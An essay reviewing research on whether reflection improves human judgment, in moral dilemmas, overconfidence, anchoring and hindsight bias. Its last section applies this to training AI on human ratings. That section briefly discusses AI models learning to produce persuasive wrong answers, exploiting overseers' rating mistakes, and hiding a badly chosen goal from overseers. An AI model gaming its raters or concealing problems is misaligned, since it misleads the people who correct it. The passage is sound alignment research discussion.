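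Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model gives reasoning a smaller role. On this model, people sense that something is wrong, and reasoning mostly comes afterward, to defend the verdict to others. The reasons they give may change other people's intuitions, which is the social part of the model. A person who thinks alone for longer should usually end up with more reasons and the same verdict. *The centrality of reasoning in moral judgments*, by Waltzer, Samuelson and Dahl, describes a more cynical view, in which people do what suits them and then invent moral reasons to justify it.

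### Do people really lack reasons?

Haidt's best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people stick to a moral verdict although they can't give reasons for it. In 2000, he and his colleagues asked people about acts that seem wrong but apparently harm nobody, such as a brother and sister having sex once, in secret and with contraception. *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) lists two signs of dumbfounding: people admit that they have no reasons, or they fall back on statements like "it's just wrong" or "because it's incest".

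Royzman, Kim and Leeman challenged this in 2015. People might condemn the act because it could cause harm, or because they think breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself. When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, the remaining dumbfounding was not statistically significant.

*Reasons or Rationalisations* replies that endorsing a reason isn't enough. This seems right, since people who received a wrong solution to the selection task also found reasons for it. But people who can't explain a verdict may still be responding to something real, as the neonatal nurses were. A better test is whether people apply their reason to other cases. Someone who condemns the siblings because of a remote risk of harm should also condemn other acts that carry the same risk.

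People who score well on tests of reflection seem to condemn fewer acts. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly* reports that, in a large sample of US adults, people with higher CRT scores tended to call only intrinsically harmful acts morally wrong, while low scorers condemned acts more indiscriminately. Political orientation, age and education did not fully explain the difference. Like other correlations with CRT scores, this one doesn't show that thinking for longer would change anyone's moral judgments.

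### Most utilitarian verdicts come at once

In 2019, Bago and De Neys tested Greene's account by asking people for a quick verdict on each dilemma and then a considered one (the two-response paradigm). De Neys (2020) reports in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* that in the vast majority of cases, people whose considered verdict was utilitarian had also given that verdict the first time. If utilitarian verdicts required deliberation, these people should usually have started with the opposite verdict.

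People who refuse the sacrifice also seem to notice, without deliberating, that making it would lead to the better outcome. Researchers compare ordinary dilemmas with ones in which the act would kill five people to save one, so that refusing also gives the better outcome. According to De Neys, people who refuse are typically slower and less confident on the ordinary dilemmas. In *Dual processes and moral conflict*, Białek and De Neys (2017) found signs of conflict between refusing and the better outcome even when people had little capacity to deliberate.

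These results show that people can reach either verdict quickly, but they do not rule out that earlier deliberation shaped their views. The trolley problem is famous, and someone who settled on an answer years ago can repeat it in a second.

Experiments that limit deliberation give Greene's account mixed support. Gawronski and colleagues note that some found fewer utilitarian verdicts under time pressure or cognitive load, several found no effect, and a few found more. Capraro, Everett and Earp add in *Priming intuition disfavors instrumental harm but not impartial beneficence* that killing one person to save several is only part of utilitarianism, which also asks people to help strangers as much as those close to them. They found that encouraging people to rely on intuition made them less favorable to such killing but not to impartial helping.

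In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts that sacrificial dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage, that separate emotional and rational processes produce the conflict in these dilemmas, but he says the dual-process theory needs revision.

De Neys points out that even if utilitarian verdicts did come from deliberation, they wouldn't necessarily be right. The association between deliberation and correct answers comes from problems like the bat and ball, and the trolley problem wasn't designed to have a correct answer.

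Researchers also disagree about generosity. Some claim that intuition favors cooperation and deliberation makes people more selfish. In the replication by 21 laboratories, hurried people were no more generous when the analysis included every participant. A 2019 meta-analysis by Rand, one of the claim's original proponents, found that limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition increased cooperative choices by 3.1% on average. De Neys adds that people who answer twice in such games typically make the same choice both times, whether it is generous or selfish. Even a large effect would not show whether deliberation had improved anyone's judgment, because people don't agree on how much a person should share.

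### Thinking about reasons

A verdict on a trolley problem doesn't show why someone gave it. People who score high on measures of psychopathy are more likely than others to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. They might care more about saving lives, but it seems more likely that they mind killing less. People who reject the sacrifice may be following a moral rule, or they may just prefer to do nothing.

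Gawronski and his collaborators separate these motives with the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. It uses four kinds of dilemma.

| Dilemma | Consequences favor | The norm favors |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids an act that does more good than harm | Acting | Not acting |
| A norm forbids an act that does more harm than good | Not acting | Not acting |
| A norm requires an act that does more good than harm | Acting | Acting |
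| A norm requires an act that does more harm than good | Not acting | Acting |

The model assumes that a person goes by the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. In the first kind of dilemma, which includes the trolley problem, the chance that they approve of acting is

P(approve) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

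With C at 0.2, N at 0.3 and I at 0.5, the probability of approval in the first kind of dilemma is 48%. Suppose it falls to about 40% after some reflection. The person may have come to care more about the norm (N = 0.5) or less about the consequences (C = 0.08). We can tell which from the second kind of dilemma, where approval would fall from 28% to 20% if the person cared more about the norm, but rise to 32% if they cared less about the consequences. Using this method, researchers found that people high in psychopathy were less sensitive than other people to consequences as well as to norms.

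*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) used the model in three experiments. The samples were 165, 249 and 503 people, who each judged 48 dilemmas, according to a news summary, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). Some people had to think about reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on intuition. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences only in the second.

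This result is nearly the reverse of what Greene's account predicts. Extra time does not seem to explain the effect, because differences in response times did not consistently account for it. In the third experiment, people who thought about their intuitions instead of reasons showed no such increase. However, the researchers didn't control which reasons people considered, and a rule like "do not lie" may be easier to put into words than a comparison of outcomes.

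The conclusion also depends on the model. *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, part of a published exchange about the model, raises the concern that the model's results may partly reflect how people interpret ambiguous dilemmas. The model's defenders reply that its critics have misunderstood it.

### Philosophers asked to reflect

Professional philosophers have had more practice than most people at reflecting on moral dilemmas, so they should be hard to sway with irrelevant details. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. The researchers told a random half of the participants to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine different versions of each case. This half also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for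 the others.

Each participant rated the switch case and either the footbridge or the trapdoor case. The order of the two cases greatly affected whether participants rated them the same.

| Pair of cases | Same rating, switch first | Same rating, switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge and switch | 24% | 45% |
| Trapdoor and switch | 46% | 70% |

People who had just condemned pushing a man off a bridge tended to judge flipping the switch more harshly. This order effect was about as large for philosophers as for other academics, and telling people to reflect did not reduce it. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less affected. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two actions equally rose from 26% when the switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, it rose from 42% to 52%. The difference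 between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but there was no sign that specialists resist the effect.

Reflection changed people's verdicts. Those told to reflect gave both cases the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% for people who weren't, and they judged the footbridge and trapdoor killings more harshly. We can't say whether this made their judgments more or less consistent without choosing a moral theory. A utilitarian would say they were treating equivalent cases differently, while a supporter of the doctrine of double effect would say they had noticed a real difference.

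The researchers also tested whether wording affected choices between two programs to fight a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would certainly save 200. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Some participants read how many people would be saved under each program, and others read how many would die. On the first such problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths, compared with 32% when they mentioned people saved. For other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Reflection made no detectable difference to this wording effect either.

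One defense is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which would make both choices sensible. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people would then have responded to the wording the same way on the second problem, but their choices there moved closer to an even split.

The order of cases may affect judgments about general principles less than judgments about particular cases. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 62% or 46% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, depending on the order of the cases. In this study, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that chance could easily explain. About four in ten philosophers in this study didn't endorse the doctrine, so years of professional reflection have not brought them to agreement.

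### Cases on which philosophers agree

Philosophers largely agree about some cases outside ethics, so researchers can test whether reflection brings other people closer to the philosophers' view. In one case, Wanda looks at a station clock that stopped days ago but happens to show the right time. Most philosophers say that she doesn't know what time it is, while the public is divided. Some philosophers dismiss surveys of the public, arguing that they collect only hasty reactions.

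Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tested this defense in five experiments with about 1,800 people, using the clock case and three others about knowledge, belief and the meaning of names. They made some people wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for a right answer, told others they would have to explain their answers, and gave others a math puzzle first to prompt analytical thinking.

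Kneer and colleagues count a difference in only 2 of 18 comparisons with a control group, both in a repetition of the clock experiment. In both, reflection moved people away from the philosophers' answer. Tested separately, only the promise of double pay had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004, against p = 0.15 for having to give reasons). In the first clock experiment, people in these two conditions had leaned slightly toward the philosophers' answer. With 18 comparisons, about one should appear significant by chance, so the results are consistent with reflection having no effect. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed small effects.

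*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect* (2026) examines another case, in which people are more willing to say that a boss knew about a side effect if it was harmful than if it was helpful. In three experiments meant to reduce errors, people saw both versions together, took the CRT, or had this tendency explained to them. The paper uses the results to challenge the idea that the tendency is just a mistake.

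In these experiments, people thought alone and usually only briefly. Some defenders of philosophical method mean something more demanding by reflection, such as a conversation in which another person varies the example and draws out what each answer implies. Kneer and colleagues did not test this kind of reflection, but they reply that the more demanding the definition, the less likely philosophers' own judgments about cases are to meet it.

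## Instructed reflection: considering the opposite and estimating again

Kneer and colleagues gave people more time or stronger incentives, but mostly let them decide what to think about. People left to themselves tend to look for support for the answer they already have, so extra time may only help them find more support. Researchers can instead ask them to do something they wouldn't otherwise do, such as look for a reason they might be wrong. Doctors who list the findings against each possible diagnosis do a version of this. It doesn't always work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to consider arguments against their first reaction, but the order of the cases still swayed them.

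### "Be fair" or "consider the opposite"

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to read two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. The researchers had invented both studies, as *Evaluating ‘Pros’ And ‘Cons’* (1998) explains. Each side was more convinced by the study that supported its view.

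Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of correcting this bias. They told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible and others to consider the opposite. Someone reading a study of the death penalty can do this by asking whether its methods would seem just as good if the results had gone the other way. Considering the opposite reduced the bias more than trying to be fair did. A second experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. For example, a person who thinks a new colleague is outgoing may ask her about parties but not about evenings spent alone. Considering the opposite again reduced the bias more than trying to be fair.

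The instruction to be fair probably does little because most people think they are already being fair, and it doesn't tell them what to do differently. It also makes the researchers' hopes more obvious than the instruction to consider the opposite does, so it should have worked at least as well if participants had just been trying to please the researchers. Considering the opposite also helped when the reading materials, rather than an instruction, brought the opposite possibility to mind. But Lord and colleagues tested only 150 people across the two experiments, which is too few to measure precisely how much each instruction helps.

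### A reason against one's own answer

People are often surer of their answers than they should be. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) describes earlier research in which people who said they were 90% sure were right only about 75% of the time, and people who said they were certain were wrong about 20% of the time. Koriat and colleagues suspected that people focus on evidence for the answer they chose and neglect evidence against it.

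In their first experiment, 68 people answered questions such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. They answered ten questions in the ordinary way and then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against both answers. Overconfidence (average confidence minus the percentage of right answers) fell from 9.1 points to 2.8. But people spent about three minutes on each question when writing reasons, so the improvement could have come from the extra time or effort.

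The second experiment is more informative because it varied the kind of reason. Two hundred people chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons and then said how sure they were. The researchers compared these answers with earlier ones the same people had given without writing reasons. They calculated a calibration score, the average squared difference between how sure people were and how often they were right. A perfect score is 0, and answers given with 90% confidence that are right 75% of the time score 0.15², or 0.0225.

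| Reasons written | Overconfidence, before and after (points) | Calibration score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8, 9.4 | 0.020, 0.018 |
| One against the chosen answer | 7.4, 5.2 | 0.015, 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7, 5.7 | 0.012, 0.006 |

Writing a reason for the chosen answer made almost no difference, probably because people think of such reasons anyway. This counts against the idea that any extra effort helps. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, the only statistically significant change in the table. Koriat and colleagues were puzzled that writing one reason of each kind had no significant effect. But the calibration score fell by 0.006 whether people wrote both reasons or only the opposing one, so there is little sign that the supporting reason cancelled out the opposing one.

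In the first experiment, people were more confident when they had listed stronger reasons for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56), but their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the reasons they had listed for the rejected one (0.03). People may therefore ignore even good counter-reasons that they have written down when they decide how sure to be.

Counter-reasons affected people's confidence more than their accuracy. In the second experiment, people answered 65.3% of the questions correctly after writing a reason against their answer, compared with 63.8% before, a difference that could easily be chance. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible explanations of why considering the opposite works. People may settle on a point between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. Either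 process would help overconfident people but mislead those whose confidence is justified.

### Arguing against a number

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered. In the best-known demonstration, people said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than a number from a wheel of fortune, and then estimated the percentage. The average estimate was 45% for those who had considered 65% and 25% for those who had considered 10%. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) note that neither prizes for accuracy nor explicit warnings had reduced the effect.

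One study tested counter-arguments on 60 mechanics and car dealers in Germany. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel with a dent. He told some of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and told the others 5,000 marks. He asked whether this figure was too high or too low, and then what the car was worth. Before asking these questions, he told half of the experts that a friend thought the figure was too high (or too low), and asked for arguments against the figure.

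Experts who didn't get this extra question estimated 3,563 marks on average after the high figure and 2,520 after the low one, a gap of 1,043 marks. Those who did get it averaged 3,130 and 2,783, a gap of 347. But the friend's opinion was also evidence, and experts may have moved toward it without thinking of any arguments. It may also have made them feel free to contradict a customer.

In the second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, such as Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election. They first considered a figure of 20% for one event and 80% for the other, which the researchers told them were random. Some students then listed three arguments that the events would happen, and others listed three that they wouldn't. Estimates moved in the direction of the arguments, whichever figure the students had considered, but the gap between estimates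 made after the high and low figures did not shrink significantly.

Students who argued against a high figure gave lower estimates on average (0.26 standard deviations below the mean) than students who argued against a low one (0.12 above it). This suggests that counter-arguments push estimates away from an anchor, perhaps too far, rather than removing its influence. With about ten students per group, though, this reversal could be chance. Mussweiler and colleagues themselves warn that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgment if a person corrects for an influence that doesn't exist.

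Later tests have had mixed results. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite after a high anchor lowered people's ratings of a supplier's costs by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was significant only on a one-sided test, and there was no clear effect on ratings of the supplier's service. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 people rated the guilt of an innocent suspect in a police investigation. Encouraging them to try to disprove their beliefs did not make their ratings more accurate. The researchers suggest that their instructions were too brief to overcome the bias.

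The broadest recent evidence comes from teaching students to avoid biases, by many methods besides this one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. Trained students did better than control groups by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Every trial's methods had a high or unclear risk of bias, and it is uncertain whether the training improves students' decisions outside the classroom.

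### When looking for reasons backfires

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, tested whether thinking of more counter-reasons does more to reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning the outcome. In one experiment, 79 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The researchers told most of them who had won, naming the British to some and the Gurkhas to others. They asked some of these students for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. Students then estimated how likely they would have considered the outcome if they hadn't known it.

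| What students knew and did | Average estimate for the side that won |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the outcome | 48% |
| Knew the outcome, listed no thoughts | 58% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for two thoughts | 54% |
| Knew the outcome, asked for ten thoughts | 68% |

(Students who didn't know the outcome estimated the chances of one side or the other.)

Students asked for ten thoughts managed almost nine on average. They had many more reasons to doubt that the outcome was inevitable than students asked for two, yet they thought that outcome more likely. They also found the task much harder, giving it a median rating of 6 out of 7 for difficulty, compared with 3. Sanna and colleagues think these students took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have ended differently. The drop from 58% to 54% among students asked for two thoughts was not statistically significant, so the experiment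 isn't good evidence that a short list helps.

*Debiasing the hindsight bias* supports this explanation with two experiments on a college football game and the 2000 US presidential election. Asking people for 12 thoughts increased their hindsight bias, unless they blamed the difficulty of producing them on their own lack of knowledge, in which case the bias tended to shrink.

It is sometimes reasonable to draw a conclusion from a failed search. If a military historian spends an hour looking for ways the Gurkhas could have won and finds two, there probably aren't many. But a student who has read only one paragraph about the war would struggle to find ten even if there were hundreds.

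The number at which the task becomes hard must depend on the person and the question. Some of Koriat and colleagues' participants struggled to write even one reason against their own answer, and the researchers excluded 11 people who wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. A person who is sure of something may therefore need help finding counter-reasons. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes a technique that gives people three counter-arguments and asks them to consider these and think of others.

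### Estimating again

People can also make a second estimate and average it with the first. The average of many people's guesses, for example about the weight of an ox, is often better than a typical single guess. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, found that averaging two guesses from the same person also helps, but much less than averaging guesses from two people. They estimated that guessing again immediately gives about a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, and guessing again after three weeks gives about a third.

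Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with a large sample and a plan registered in advance. The average of a person's two guesses was again more accurate than a single guess, whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later.

We can see why with a simple model. Suppose that estimates are too high by b on average (the bias), that they vary around that average with a standard deviation of σ, and that the random errors in two estimates have a correlation of ρ. The mean squared error of one estimate is b² + σ². For the average of two, it is

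b² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If b = 5 and σ = 10, one estimate has a mean squared error of 25 + 100 = 125. A person bases a second estimate on much the same memories and assumptions as the first, so ρ might be 0.8, and averaging the two reduces the error only to 25 + 90 = 115. If two people's random errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging their estimates reduces the error to 25 + 50 = 75. The table shows the error when more estimates are averaged.

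| Estimates averaged | From one person (ρ = 0.8) | From independent people (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 115 | 75 |
| 10 | 107 | 35 |
| No limit | 105 | 25 |

In this model, the second estimate is no better than the first, so replacing the first with the second gains nothing, and the whole benefit comes from averaging them. Asking yourself again gives 1 − ρ times the benefit of asking an independent person, so the fractions that Vul and Pashler reported correspond to correlations of about 0.9 for an immediate second guess and about 0.67 after three weeks. Waiting presumably helps because people partly forget how they arrived at the first guess.

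Averaging does not reduce the bias, which is why no figure in the table falls below 25. It can cancel an error only when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth. If the news leads everyone to overestimate how common murder is, averaging in a second guess, or a thousand guesses from other people, will not correct the error.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to make people's second estimates differ more from their first. They had people consider the opposite by telling them to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and make a new estimate from those reasons. Averaging the two estimates helped more with this method than when people simply estimated again. If the method lowered the correlation in the example from 0.8 to 0.5, the error of the average would fall from 115 to 100. But a far-fetched second estimate could be so inaccurate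 that the average is worse than the first estimate alone.

*On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom of the inner crowd* had people make the second estimate from another person's perspective. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the first for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another, but it did not beat estimates from two different people. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining one observer's repeated judgments also improves accuracy on a non-numerical task, deciding whether two photographs show the same unfamiliar person.

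### A rival reading of political data

Some researchers have tried to stop partisans from misreading tables that contradict their politics. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) asked 746 people, most of them British, to research a topic online for about ten minutes before showing them a table about either a skin cream or a strict immigration policy. Half searched however they liked, and the rest used a website that pairs articles with rebuttals, which should have made them think about both sides.

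The two groups read the tables about equally well. Only 43% of answers were right overall, close to the 41% in Kahan and colleagues' original experiment, and people's politics still affected how they read the immigration table. Some participants had trouble with the website, though, and without a group that did no research, we can't tell whether the research helped both groups a little. The research also had little to do with the later task, since someone who has read about the quality of medical research for ten minutes still has to notice that the rows of the table differ in size.

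*Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* describes a more targeted instruction, which made people consider competing statistical interpretations of the data before answering. People who were good with numbers were then more likely than others to choose the correct interpretation, even when it contradicted their beliefs. The researchers conclude that numerate people were biased when producing an answer but not when evaluating reasons for one. This fits Mercier and Sperber's claim that people are better at judging arguments than at producing them.

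The result doesn't separate the effect of weighing two interpretations from the effect of seeing the correct one. A partisan who wouldn't have thought to compare rates may recognize that doing so is right when someone suggests it. In that case the instruction supplies a missing method, much like adding percentages to the table. It should then mostly help people skilled enough to tell the good interpretation from the bad one, as it apparently did here.

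### Having to explain oneself

People may look for objections without any instruction if they expect someone else to raise them. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to others. Accountability was most likely to make people think self-critically when they learned of it before forming an opinion and didn't know what their audience believed. It also helped if the audience was well informed and cared how they reached the judgment, not only whether it turned out well.

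People who must justify their judgments can simply agree with their audience if they know what it thinks. If they have already committed to a position, they tend to use the extra thought to defend it. A manager who must explain a failed project to the board may therefore put more money into it. But a manager who knows from the start that the board will review how she weighs the evidence has a reason to look for weaknesses in her plan. Even under good conditions, accountability can make some mistakes worse, such as giving weight to irrelevant details to avoid seeming to have overlooked anything.

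Holding people accountable also can't teach them a method they don't know, and according to *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach*, people are unlikely to know the best strategy for their everyday decisions.

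## Considered human verdicts as a target for training AI

AI developers train their models partly on people's judgments. In a common method, a rater reads a request and two AI answers and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes the standard formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers:

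P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the AI to give answers that score highly, so it learns to produce whatever raters prefer, including wrong answers that sound right.

A rater who thought for longer might notice the mistake. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the rating method, proposes aiming for that later verdict in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. The AI would estimate how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and take the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer would rate only some actions and the AI would predict the rest, so the overseer could spend hours on a single action. In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*,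 Christiano notes that a formal version would need a definition of "upon reflection".

The overseer also has to judge how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an AI thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the AI drives. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting and 0 for a collapse, the AI waits. A rater who only picks the better of two answers doesn't indicate how much worse the other one is.

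### Three premises

The case for training on considered verdicts assumes that:

1. reflection removes more errors than it adds;
2. considered verdicts are stable and don't depend on the order or wording of the material;
3. the reasons a rater gives are the real reasons for the verdict.

Reflection is most likely to remove errors in problems like the bat and ball, where most people can check an answer. But extra time does little to help raters who don't know the right method, as in the Linda problem, and it makes mistakes more likely when the evidence is misleading. For example, a rater who treats a confident tone as a sign of knowledge may become more convinced the longer they read. In matters of taste, such as which of two poems is better, looking for reasons may lead people to choose something they later like less.

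Even a few remaining errors can cause trouble. Christiano notes that the overseer may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an AI that searches for the highest rating may find those actions. He proposes applying the test of the overseer's approval to the AI's internal decisions too, since the overseer wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes.

Considered verdicts are fairly stable when a person can prove the answer. Moral verdicts are less stable, since the order of two dilemmas swayed even philosophers told to reflect. Christiano worries about another kind of instability, in which a person who thinks for a very long time might come to care less about the real world or decide that they are living in a simulation. He therefore prefers a few hours of thought at a desk under normal conditions. That limit doesn't address order effects, which appeared after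 only a minute or two of thought.

Ordinary ratings aren't very stable either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared AI answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, so they should have known what they wanted. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few pairs this difference could be chance. The researchers didn't test whether longer thought would have made the choices more stable.

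Choices between answers with similar scores may matter a great deal in training. Wu trained small reward models after reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing a random 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of choices in which the two answers' scores were closest erased nearly all of what the model had learned, while reversing the 30% in which they were furthest apart left most of it intact.

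Whether raters report their reasons accurately matters mainly if developers train on those reasons as well as the verdicts, or use them to decide which raters to trust. Raters can usually report the steps of a calculation, but they may be wrong about what caused a preference, as the shoppers choosing stockings were.

Wu tested raters for choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. They reported only 9% of the 200 swaps. One person chose a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet. Some participants probably noticed more swaps than they reported, since nine who had reported none described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward.

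Wu argues that unreported swaps corrupt the training data whether or not people notice them. But the raters had already made their choices when the swaps happened, so the experiment is weak evidence about how accurate those choices were. It is better evidence that developers can't rely on written reasons to check the choices.

### More time and explicit criteria

There is little direct evidence on whether longer thought improves ratings, because researchers have mostly recorded how long raters take without varying it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 people compare pairs of AI answers in blurred text that became readable only under the mouse pointer. Three people judged each pair. Raters who agreed were more likely to have reread something. Those who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315) and more often went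 back and forth between the two answers.

The slower reading may just mean that these pairs were harder to judge, and raters who agree can all be wrong. People reread the answer they eventually chose in 38% of cases and the one they rejected in 25%, so many may have been confirming a choice rather than testing it. Response times were also only a weak signal of how strongly raters preferred an answer in the data used for *ResponseRank* (2025).

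In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, a task with known right answers. The time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (less than 0.04). After the researchers accounted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower people were more accurate. They caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones. Participants caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules, so many participants probably needed knowledge more than time.

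Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures, both correct and incorrect, and their accuracy barely changed. Raters may likewise disagree with an AI less often if developers ask them to explain only their disagreements.

Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, but an experiment with lawyers gives this little support. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI wrote legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers evaluated them. On some tasks the lawyers compared two documents, which took a median of 1.9 minutes. On others they scored each document against a list of criteria, which took 4.7 minutes. The lawyers favored the document meant to be better 67% of the time when comparing and 54% of the time when scoring.

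The better documents also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about two thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Without length's contribution, the comparisons would have been right about 56% of the time, little better than the scores. The lawyers may have had good reason to prefer longer documents, since a thorough analysis takes more words. Because scoring a document is a different task from comparing two, the experiment doesn't show that taking more time made anyone's judgment worse.

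### Discussing the verdict

Raters can also reflect together. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 AI-written research proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. These judgments have no answer key, so the table shows how often a researcher agreed with those in the other pair about which of two proposals was better.

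| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It may have helped researchers recognize which of their opinions others would share, since agreement rose only for the judgments they were strongly confident in. But that rise is based on about 70 comparisons before the discussion and about as many after, so it could be due to chance. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, which suggests that any benefit came from talking and not just from combining two opinions.

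Baig and colleagues then built a test for AI models from 92 pairs of proposals. They kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time, while the best AI model agreed 60% of the time. The 77% describes agreement on the clearest cases, so it doesn't measure how much reflection improves a typical judgment.

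The researchers' conversations suggest why more thought might not bring them to agree. According to an AI model's classification of 129 disagreements, one person had misread the proposal in 17%, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Careful reading or a literature search could resolve many of these. More time alone is unlikely to settle two other kinds of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about predictions, such as whether a technique would work, and in 21% they disagreed about how to weigh qualities such as importance and novelty.

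They also didn't have long to think. A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Christiano has a few hours in mind.

### The case for reflective approval

Immediate approval also has errors. De Langis and colleagues found that raters often skip the ends of answers, especially answers they reject, so they may miss a serious mistake in the last paragraph. If quick raters also favor length for its own sake, an AI trained on their choices will learn to write long answers with strong openings. Collecting more quick ratings won't fix this if the raters share the bias.

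Christiano also argues that poor verdicts do limited damage in his design. If the overseer is too apathetic to rate carefully, the AI should behave halfheartedly, and people will soon notice. By contrast, an AI that pursues a badly chosen goal has a reason to hide the problem. This argument is reassuring about careless verdicts, but less so about actions that still look good to the overseer after hours of thought.

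Most psychology experiments tested people thinking alone and without tools. Christiano's overseer could use powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. He could also judge smaller steps, for example by rating which moves a chess program should examine instead of which move it should play. This could split a judgment that is too hard for him into several he can check.

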